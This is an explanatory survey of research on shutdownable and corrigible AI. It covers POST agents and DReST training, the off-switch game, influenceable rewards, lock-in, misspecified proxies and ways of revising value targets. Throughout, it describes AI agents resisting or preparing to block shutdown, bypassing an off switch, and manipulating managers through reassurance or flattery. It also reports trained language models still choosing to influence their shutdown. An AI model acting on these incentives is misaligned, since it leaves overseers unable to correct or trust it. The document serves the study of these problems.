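Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose, for example, that staying on is worth 10 and that the chance of a press is 30% if the agent does nothing, 5% if it interferes to prevent a press, and 95% if it tries to cause one.

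| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.9 |

An agent has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button only if it values the outcomes of the button being pressed and not pressed exactly equally, and any small improvement to either outcome breaks the tie. An agent that cares enough about outcomes to be useful will therefore rarely be neutral about the button.

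That last step relies on completeness, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to violate completeness. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory's length is the time before shutdown. A POST agent can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has none between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, however much the longer one is improved.

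### How a gap in preferences could keep the switch working

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. This suggests that a POST agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that real-world actions only make some lifespans more likely than others, so the agent is choosing between gambles.

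Thornley then adds a condition he calls Neutrality, which he expects any competent agent to meet. An agent with no preference among lengths of life won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. Similarly, a customer with no preference among ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to bias a spinning wheel that decides which flavour the customer gets.

His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. He chose a bad goal because the design is supposed to work even when training fails to give an agent a good one.

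| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each time shutdown could come. Allowing it yields 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late, so the neutral agent allows it.

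The argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for any given length of life. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since resisting uses time and energy, but he discusses exceptions. Suppose surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful, so it expects to make 10 paperclips in a long life after resisting. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, and Neutrality no longer determines what the agent chooses. Thornley replies that surviving a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would probably fail. His reply is plausible as long as feeble attempts do fail.

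A neutral agent may also prepare to resist shutdown. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, a money-making agent will learn from a coin toss whether it would earn $2 or $5 over a long life. If it would earn $5, people will probably shut it down early, when it has made $2. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will block shutdown in the $5 case. The agent still earns $2 if it is shut down early, but its average earnings over a long life rise from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of the long lives are ones that earn $5. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot. Thornley accepts this as a flaw but expects it to matter little in practice, because such robots use up resources and the agent has to be able to commit itself before it learns the result of the toss.

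### Training with DReST

To produce POST agents, Thornley and his colleagues designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent plays the same small game many times, with no memory of earlier rounds. It collects coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward in round $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

where $c$ is the value of the coins it collects, $m$ the most it could have collected in a life of that length, $k$ the number of lengths available, and $a$ the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length. The constant $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

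With two rounds, two possible lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that always collects everything it can gets a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second, it gets 0.95 if it repeats its choice of length and 1.05 if it changes. Always choosing the same length therefore gives 1.95 in total. The agent can't remember its earlier choice in order to alternate, so it does best by choosing each length with equal probability, which gives slightly over 2 on average. Because the reward is divided by $m$, the agent also gets no extra reward for living longer just because more coins are available.

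Two measures show whether the training has worked:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l), \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\max \mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}$$

Here $P(l)$ is the probability that the agent's life has length $l$, and $C$ is the value of the coins it collects. With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for always choosing the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its life. An agent that maximises the DReST reward over two or more rounds provably gets the highest possible score on both.

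In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found that simple agents could learn this behaviour in a gridworld. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality, while agents rewarded only for coins scored 0. On Usefulness, the DReST agents scored 0.74 with both algorithms, and the coin-only agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The researchers suspect that acting at random made the DReST agents less likely to overfit their training grids.

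They also trained language models, but later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the results. They reran the experiments with larger models and published the new results in October 2026 as an update to *Towards shutdownable agents*. Each training prompt described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose between shutdown times and between better and worse work. After training, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality and at least 0.99 on Usefulness. Models trained with ordinary rewards scored at most 0.06 on Neutrality.

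A harder test used a kind of choice that was not in the training. In one prompt, a model writing a case brief has a 35% chance of a late shutdown. It can raise that chance to 75% by spending time on a script. Doing so lowers its score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late, but raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A model that maximises expected score therefore writes the script, and a neutral model doesn't. The table gives the share of answers in which models chose to influence shutdown, accepting a lower score whether it came early or late. It covers the main test and one where this choice raised the expected score only slightly.

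| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved all four models towards the 0% that a fully neutral model would score, but on the main test they still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers. Added randomness can't explain all of the change, because it would push the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that on the small-gain test. The models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work within a given length of life, which Neutrality allows. However, the choices in these tests were hypothetical.

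### The money-pump objection

Agents with incomplete preferences can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Suppose a POST agent has a long life with an extra dollar and is offered a short life in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It is then offered a long life without the dollar in exchange for the short one, and again it may accept. If it accepts each trade with probability one half, it loses the dollar a quarter of the time.

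A capable agent might notice the risk of losing a dollar and fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. It might then prefer long lives and start to resist shutdown, which is a more serious safety problem than the lost dollar.

Thornley replies that the agent can use resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. After it gives up the long life with the dollar, it refuses the long life without it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's preference between two options depends on what happened earlier. Thornley cares only that an agent can behave this way and that developers can train it to. His proposal also makes this pump less likely in practice. If every real action leaves some chance of every length of life, the agent never has to choose between a life that is certainly short and one that is certainly long.

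Neutral agents face another money pump because they violate independence, one of the four conditions of the utility theorem. Thornley answers that changing its own preferences would be difficult for an agent and take resources, and that people can make it require more of both effort and resources. The protection then comes from the security around the agent as well as from its preferences.

### What a request changes, and what neutrality costs

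Thorstad doubts that Thornley's 2024 theorem describes the situation people worry about. The theorem deals with an agent's unconditional preferences when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, even though its preference conditional on a request is to let go.

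A shutdown request gives the agent new evidence. Suppose the agent thought that carrying on had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 and would otherwise be worth 10. The expected value of carrying on is then 8.99, so the agent would prefer it to shutting down, which is worth 0. If an urgent request raises the chance of disaster to 5%, the expected value falls to −40.5, and the agent would rather shut down. A request can also matter to an agent that cares about people's wishes. Such an agent may not mind tampering with its shutdown button but may object to doing so after someone has told it to stop.

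This objection is strong against using the theorem as proof that advanced AI would resist shutdown in a crisis. It is weaker against Thornley's design, because both effects of a request depend on the agent caring about disasters or about what people want, and Thornley intends POST for agents that care about neither. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects such extreme indifference has to argue for it, since an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still listen to an emphatic warning.

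His other criticism is about performance. In his example, a life lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents often learn to press the button and collect both available coins. A DReST agent chooses at random between the short life and the long one. Both agents get the maximum Usefulness score, because the measure compares each life only with the best life of the same length.

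The loss grows with the value of the long life. If the short life offered 2 coins and the long one 100, an agent that chose each equally often would average 51 coins instead of 100. If there were ten lengths and only one offered coins, an agent that chose evenly among them would miss 90% of what it could have collected. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness.

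Thornley argues that the loss is smaller outside such games, because real agents choose between gambles. With a few more conditions, he proves that a neutral agent picks the gamble $X$ with the highest

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)$$

where $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the life has length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent behaves as if it couldn't affect them. It can still be patient. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The sums are $1 + 1 = 2$ and $0 + 3 = 3$, so it waits for the $3.

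But an agent that ignores those probabilities can give up most of its expected earnings. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1, with a 99% chance of staying on to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 1% chance of staying on to earn the same $100. A neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101), even though the expected total is $3 for stealing and $100 for working.

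Thorstad compares such agents to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. That reasoning is a mistake for people who care whether they go to jail, but a POST agent doesn't care how long it runs. This means the agent isn't being irrational, but its user still loses the $100. Thornley adds that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which works for mistakes they notice in time and can undo.

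### A reason to defer

In the work described so far, the agent knows its objective. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an AI whose objective is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but which is unsure what those preferences are. In their off-switch game, the AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) restates the main result, which is that the AI always does best to wait if the action might be good or bad and the person knows which.

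Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Switching off is worth 0. Acting straight away is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$ on average. If the AI waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. In general, where $u$ is the value of the action,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0)$$

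The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the AI can do alone. This kind of objective gives the AI a reason to keep the off switch working, whereas POST only removes a reason to disable it.

The AI has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident in its own judgment or less confident in the person's. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting in the same example is still worth 5.08. But if the AI is 99% sure that the action is good, then with the same error rate acting is worth 9.82 and waiting only 8.90, so it acts without permission.

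An AI may have a reason to act alone even if the person's judgment is perfect, when each knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code is for old computers or new ones, and only the person knows whether the computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

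| Computer | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on a new computer, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The pair do better if the AI runs old-style code without asking and waits only when it has new-style code, which raises the average to $(3-1+0+5)/4 = 1.75$. The best possible AI therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the person's goal and the person is rational.

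If the AI could tell the person which code it has, the person could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2, and the AI would again have a reason to defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that two partial measures, giving the person more information and allowing limited communication, can each make the best AI defer less.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) argues that uncertainty isn't enough unless the AI also allows for gaps in people's preferences. RLHF usually makes labellers pick one of two replies even when they can't rank them, so a labeller may pick one reply today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat this inconsistency as error, and an AI that considers people unreliable has less reason to defer to them. Thornley, by contrast,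 wants gaps in the agent's own preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues also want a shutdown instruction to outrank every other consideration. If obeying it were worth 100 points, a task worth 150 would justify ignoring it. They therefore rank options by obedience first and use the value of the task only to break ties. But then even a tiny chance of missing an instruction outweighs any task, so an agent that took the rule literally could spend all its time checking for messages.

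### Corrigibility as the only target

Even a perfectly neutral agent would meet only some of the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set. It wouldn't use any resources to repair a broken shutdown button, because that would mean giving up resources to make an early shutdown more likely. POST also doesn't guarantee that any new agents the first one builds will be neutral, although Thornley expects simple copies of it to be.

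The alignment researcher Max Harms argued in 2024 for a more ambitious design, in which corrigibility is the system's only goal. Such an assistant would write a report because its manager asked, not because it valued finished reports for their own sake, and it would stop if the manager asked it to. All four conditions would follow from the single aim of keeping people able to understand, correct and redirect it. For example, it would repair the button without being specifically trained to.

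Harms's main argument is that a second goal gives the system something to gain by being less corrigible. An assistant that also cares about reports will at some point find a report important enough to justify a small deception. A system whose only goal is corrigibility has no other goal to trade it against. Harms also hopes that small errors in making a system corrigible can be repaired, since a roughly corrigible system should help people find and fix its flaws. Full alignment with human values lacks this safety margin, because a system with slightly wrong values has a reason to protect them.

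Harms and Thornley disagree most on what training can achieve. Harms considers corrigibility a fairly simple idea that a system could learn as a whole. Thornley thinks that even an aversion to resisting shutdown is complicated, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an assistant resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by doing good work. Developers can observe the length of a trajectory directly, so they can reward POST much more accurately than they can reward an aversion to resisting shutdown.

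A purely corrigible system would also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, because it would have no values of its own to make it refuse a harmful order. Developers would also need to train it on some measure of corrigibility, and that measure would be another proxy. For example, an assistant rewarded for how much control its manager reports having could learn to make the manager feel in control while making the important decisions itself.

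## Following values that change

A corrigible assistant changes its objective when its manager tells it to, but people's values can change without an instruction. Last year the manager wanted costs in every summary, and now the manager chooses summaries about risks. The manager may have come to care more about risks, perhaps after losing a supplier. The assistant may have caused the change by filling a year of summaries with alarming stories. Or the manager may always have cared about risks, and the developers misdescribed what the manager wanted.

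The manager's new choices look the same in all three cases, but each case calls for a different response. If the manager's own views changed, the assistant should usually follow them. If the assistant caused the change, following it would reward the assistant for its influence. If the developers made a mistake, they should correct the objective and perhaps check last year's summaries.

### What a frozen objective does

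Suppose the developers freeze either a list of five required facts, all about costs, or a reward model that learned from last year's comparisons.

| What happened | Frozen list | Frozen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The manager came to care about risks | Summaries without risks still pass | Training keeps pushing towards last year's taste |
| The assistant changed the manager | The test gives the same results as before | The reward model gives the same scores as before |
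| The developers left risks out | Nothing protects risks, but the pressure stops once a summary passes | The reward may include risks anyway, if labellers liked summaries that mentioned them |

Neither frozen objective directly rewards the assistant for changing the manager's opinions, because the new opinions don't affect the score. The assistant can still change them by accident. If a year of summaries about costs persuades the manager that only costs matter, the frozen objective will seem to fit perfectly, and nobody will see a reason to revise it.

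Comparisons can capture values that developers would leave off a list because they didn't think of them. A labeller who reads whole summaries may favour those that mention a risk, even if the instructions don't cover risks, and a reward model can learn that preference. This fails if none of the summaries includes a risk.

### A decision process with changing rewards

An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers whatever affects their judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action $a_t$ can now change both the situation $s$ and the person:

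$$(s_t, \theta_t) \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;} (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}), \qquad \text{reward} = R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The $\theta$ in the reward has no time index because any version of the person can judge any step, including steps when they held different values. The model therefore leaves open which version's judgment should count.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self if the AI stops showing it to him.

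| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that moment. He gives the first piece of content −100 and every later piece 100.

| Number of steps | Total for leaving Bob alone | Total for always showing the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
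| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough period.

A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create an incentive to recommend clickbait. Clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, and a recommender that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

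### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but would hate being one. He isn't pursuing poetry, but an AI could push him into it.

| Notion | Who scores each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
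| Real-time reward | The person at that step | The AI converts Bob if it has three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even in one step, since the new Bob scores that step 100 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI still makes Derek a poet |
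| Myopic reward | The person at that step, ignoring all later steps | The AI chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | If they choose the ambitious Derek, the AI makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how they would have changed anyway | Too cautious: the AI can't help people change for the better |
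| ParetoUD | Every version, each of whom must find the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing | Too cautious: in Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

(The last name stands for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.)

Another example suggests that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI fitness trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has energy. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

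Someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to stay on the sofa won't see a conflict here. Giving the rule more information might also help, for example by letting people score the change itself as well as each step. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as future work. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each notion fails in at least one case but don't show how often real systems would have problems.

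Current methods can also be compared to these notions of reward. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Training against a frozen list of facts resembles initial reward, as does long training against a fixed reward model. RLHF in which people judge finished replies resembles final reward, the notion that most readily permits influence.

### How fresh comparisons can reshape the judges

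Collecting fresh comparisons, as in iterated RLHF, lets the reward reflect a manager's new concern about risks, but it also lets the reward reflect any influence the assistant has had on the manager. Suppose the manager rates honest summaries of risks 5 every quarter. Summaries that play down the risks get a 3 in the first quarter, while the manager is still worried, and an 8 in each later quarter, once the worry has gone. Playing down the risks therefore earns a higher total over the year, 27 compared with 20 for honest summaries.

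An assistant trained to maximize its total ratings over the year has a reason to reassure the manager, because early reassurance can raise later ratings. An assistant rewarded separately for each summary doesn't have this reason, since later ratings don't count towards earlier summaries. It can still gain by swaying the judge within a single reply, and Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as ways to do this. Retraining may not repair the damage, because a manager who no longer worries about risks will sincerely prefer the reassuring summaries.

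They base their argument on the model and on flattery that others have documented, and they don't measure how training changes judges. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew fits the pattern but isn't clean evidence for it.

A developer could look for this effect by comparing managers who use the assistant with similar managers who don't. If only the users have stopped caring about risks, the assistant is the likely cause. The comparison gets harder as more people use AI, and even a clear result wouldn't show whether the influence was good.

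People and AI can also reinforce each other's beliefs when nothing rewards influence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model one AI and $N-1$ people who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, with a weight of $\lambda_1$ on each person's belief, and announces the result. People then combine the announcement with their own measurements, giving the announcement a weight of $\lambda_2$. Nobody accounts for their own earlier beliefs already being part of the AI's answer.

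A piece of evidence from one person enters the AI's belief with weight $\lambda_1$. It comes back to each of the $N-1$ people with weight $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, and they all pass it to the AI again. Each round trip therefore multiplies the weight of old evidence by

$$g = (N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

Evidence that starts with a weight of 1 has a weight of 0.12 after 20 round trips if $g$ is 0.9, and 6.7 if $g$ is 1.1. When $g$ is above 1, old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then almost surely fails to settle on the truth. In all fifteen of their simulations with $g = 1.1$, the group settled on a false value. With 100 people, $g$ exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1.

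The weight $\lambda_1$ is how strongly the AI learns from people. Giving new judgments more weight is the obvious fix for a frozen objective, but it also strengthens this loop.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions from an online debating forum, plus an authority that summarized and announced the group's views. On one topic, two opposed camps had almost merged after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about people, because a single language model played every part. The researchers also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions came out. But diversity rose over time in some cases, and a new release can change who uses a model and what they use it for. The formal model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of people,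 both of which work against lock-in.

### When the objective omits a value

A misdescribed objective is easier to analyse, because the person's values stay fixed and only the description is wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that maximising a misdescribed objective can do unlimited harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The misdescribed objective counts only some of these attributes, and the system increases it as far as it can.

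Suppose the assistant now manages a budget. It divides resources between cost control, at level $c$, and risk control, at level $r$, with $c + r \le 4$. A level below zero means letting existing protections decay. The manager's true utility is

$$U = 2 - 2^{-c} - 2^{-r}$$

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The proxy counts only $c$.

| Cost control (the proxy) | Risk control | True utility |
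|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

Raising the proxy helps until the even split and then does harm, which has no limit if risk control can keep falling.

The theorem has two conditions. First, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least $u$ is closed and bounded.) This condition would fail if utility were $c + r$, since swapping one attribute for the other would then do no harm. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If risk control couldn't drop below 1, the assistant would end at $c = 3$ and $r = 1$, with a utility of 1.38, better than where it started.

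Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a person can use an incomplete proxy safely by updating it. They define the sensitivity of an attribute $s_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $C$ measures the resources in use. This is the utility that a little more of the attribute brings, per unit of resources. At the start of the example, the manager's sensitivity to costs is 16 times the sensitivity to risks. The manager therefore names costs as the proxy and lets the assistant move one unit, which raises utility from 0.94 to 1.38. Costs are still 4 times as sensitive, so the manager allows another unit, and utility reaches 1.50. The two sensitivities are now equal, and the manager stops the assistant. If the manager had let it move five units before checking, utility would have fallen to −0.03.

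The guarantee of improvement requires several things:

- Utility is smooth and has no increasing returns, and the resource limit is smooth and convex.
- The person always names the attributes with the highest sensitivity.
- The system moves slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy.
- It takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy.
- It doesn't interfere with the updates.

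Without the condition on waste, the system might destroy a lot of risk control for a tiny gain in cost control, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. With more than two attributes, the guarantee covers improvement but not reaching the best state.

The theorem about harm applies to proxies that always reward having more of an attribute. It doesn't apply to a target of $c = 2$, and an assistant that met this target without waste would stop at the even split. But the developer would have to know in advance that 2 was the right level. With small steps, the manager only needs to be able to tell which attribute matters more at the moment. Small steps would also suit a manager whose priorities were slowly changing.

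### Learning where values are heading

A system that follows each change in values is always a little behind, so some researchers try to represent the direction of change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century. For each of the nine centuries, they made one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 70 billion to stand in for the people of the time. They represent each model's moral outlook as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions.

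The researchers then gave an AI each century's preferences in turn. One test measures how closely the AI matches the values of the current century. Another measures how closely it matches those of the current and later centuries, with more weight on later ones. The simplest method retrains the AI on the latest preferences. Two others project past trends forward and train the AI on the forecast. The table shows the better of two versions of each method, and higher scores mean a closer match.

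| Method | Current values, RLHF | Current values, DPO | Later values, RLHF | Later values, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preferences | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| First-order forecast, one century ahead | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 |
| Second-order forecast, two centuries ahead | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 |

With DPO, forecasting didn't help, even on the test of later values. With RLHF it helped on both tests, which may have more to do with stable training than with foresight. In a third test, where the AI's replies also changed the simulated people, the second-order forecast scored 38.96 with DPO, compared with 36.65 for following the latest preferences.

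*ProgressGym* presents these results as exploratory. The texts are overwhelmingly in English, and the historical models only partly reflect the values of their time. More seriously, the scoring treats later values as better, so an AI that correctly predicted a moral decline would score well. Similarly, next year's preferences may be worse than this year's if the manager has become tired or complacent.

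In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people directly which of two values is wiser in a given context. They define one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against other concerns.

To collect these judgments, they ran a study with 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and politics:

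1. Each participant chose a difficult request to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to, and wrote the answers up as a "values card".
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
4. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one.

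The result, a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which gives a value more credit when the values it improves on also rank highly. As more people took part, a value from women who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking but slipped slightly in one that counted only direct votes. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't win.

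Like RLHF, this method collects comparisons, but participants compare reasons for choosing, not replies. A participant can add a wiser value at any time, so the top of the graph isn't final. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have influenced participants' judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. Showing other participants equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction would be a useful check. The study also recorded opinions at only one time, so it can't show whether people's values later change in the direction of the graph's arrows.

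### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more basic change, which is to stop using preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences vary with context and over time. An AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. A tool for one task would follow norms for that task, and a general assistant would follow norms for being a good assistant.

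The summariser's norms might be to represent the document accurately, include what the reader needs for the decision at hand, and avoid steering the reader's priorities. The same norms apply when the manager's concern shifts from costs to risks, although a good summary would then contain different information. The reassuring summaries that earned 27 points would violate the third norm, even though a reward for the manager's approval would encourage them.

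Norms also narrow the question a labeller has to answer. Labellers who are asked which summary they prefer combine accuracy, style and personal taste in one answer, but they apply a single standard when asked whether a summary leaves out anything the reader needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to current methods partly because those methods treat preferences and judgments against a standard as the same.

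Norms still need interpretation, and training on them requires a compliance score, which is another proxy. Norms also change, though more slowly than one person's wishes. Fair agreement among everyone affected may also be hard to reach. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. On this view, alignment depends on lasting institutions through which people can contest an objective and have it changed.

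### Written values that developers can revise

Some developers publish a document that describes how their models should behave. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) separates the general idea behind such a document from its detailed text and from the training data. The public can argue about the target at the text stage. A developer who uses constitutional AI can change one sentence of the text and have a model regenerate thousands of judgments about harmlessness, without asking labellers to start again. The change takes effect only after more training.

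OpenAI's process for its *Model Spec*, which sets out its models' intended behaviour, shows how revision can work. For one new version, OpenAI drew on feedback about the first version, alignment research and experience with deployed models. It also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and made changes based on some of the findings. OpenAI said it wanted much broader public input in future. Juggins judges that the process was not yet formal or repeatable.

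How much a provision for revision achieves depends on who controls the next version. Juggins distinguishes three arrangements:

| Target | Who changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody | A constitution that people write once and keep forever |
| Semi-static | The AI, following a procedure that people set once | Coherent extrapolated volition |
| Fully dynamic | People, with help from AI | Regular public deliberation that updates the training data |

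Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues classify it as a privileged reward, so the designers' choice of procedure determines whose judgment counts from then on.

The deliberation example comes from the AI researcher Jan Leike. In his proposal, small groups of randomly chosen people would discuss questions about values with the help of AI, and a model trained on their discussions would then simulate more discussions. New groups could meet as people's views changed. The plan keeps people in control, but the AI that helps them understand an issue could also influence what they decide.

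A fully dynamic target also depends on corrigibility, because it works only if the AI accepts changes to it. Juggins adds that such a target can become static without anyone choosing that. If a company revises its document for each new model, but one model becomes too capable for the company's training methods to change, the last version stays in force.
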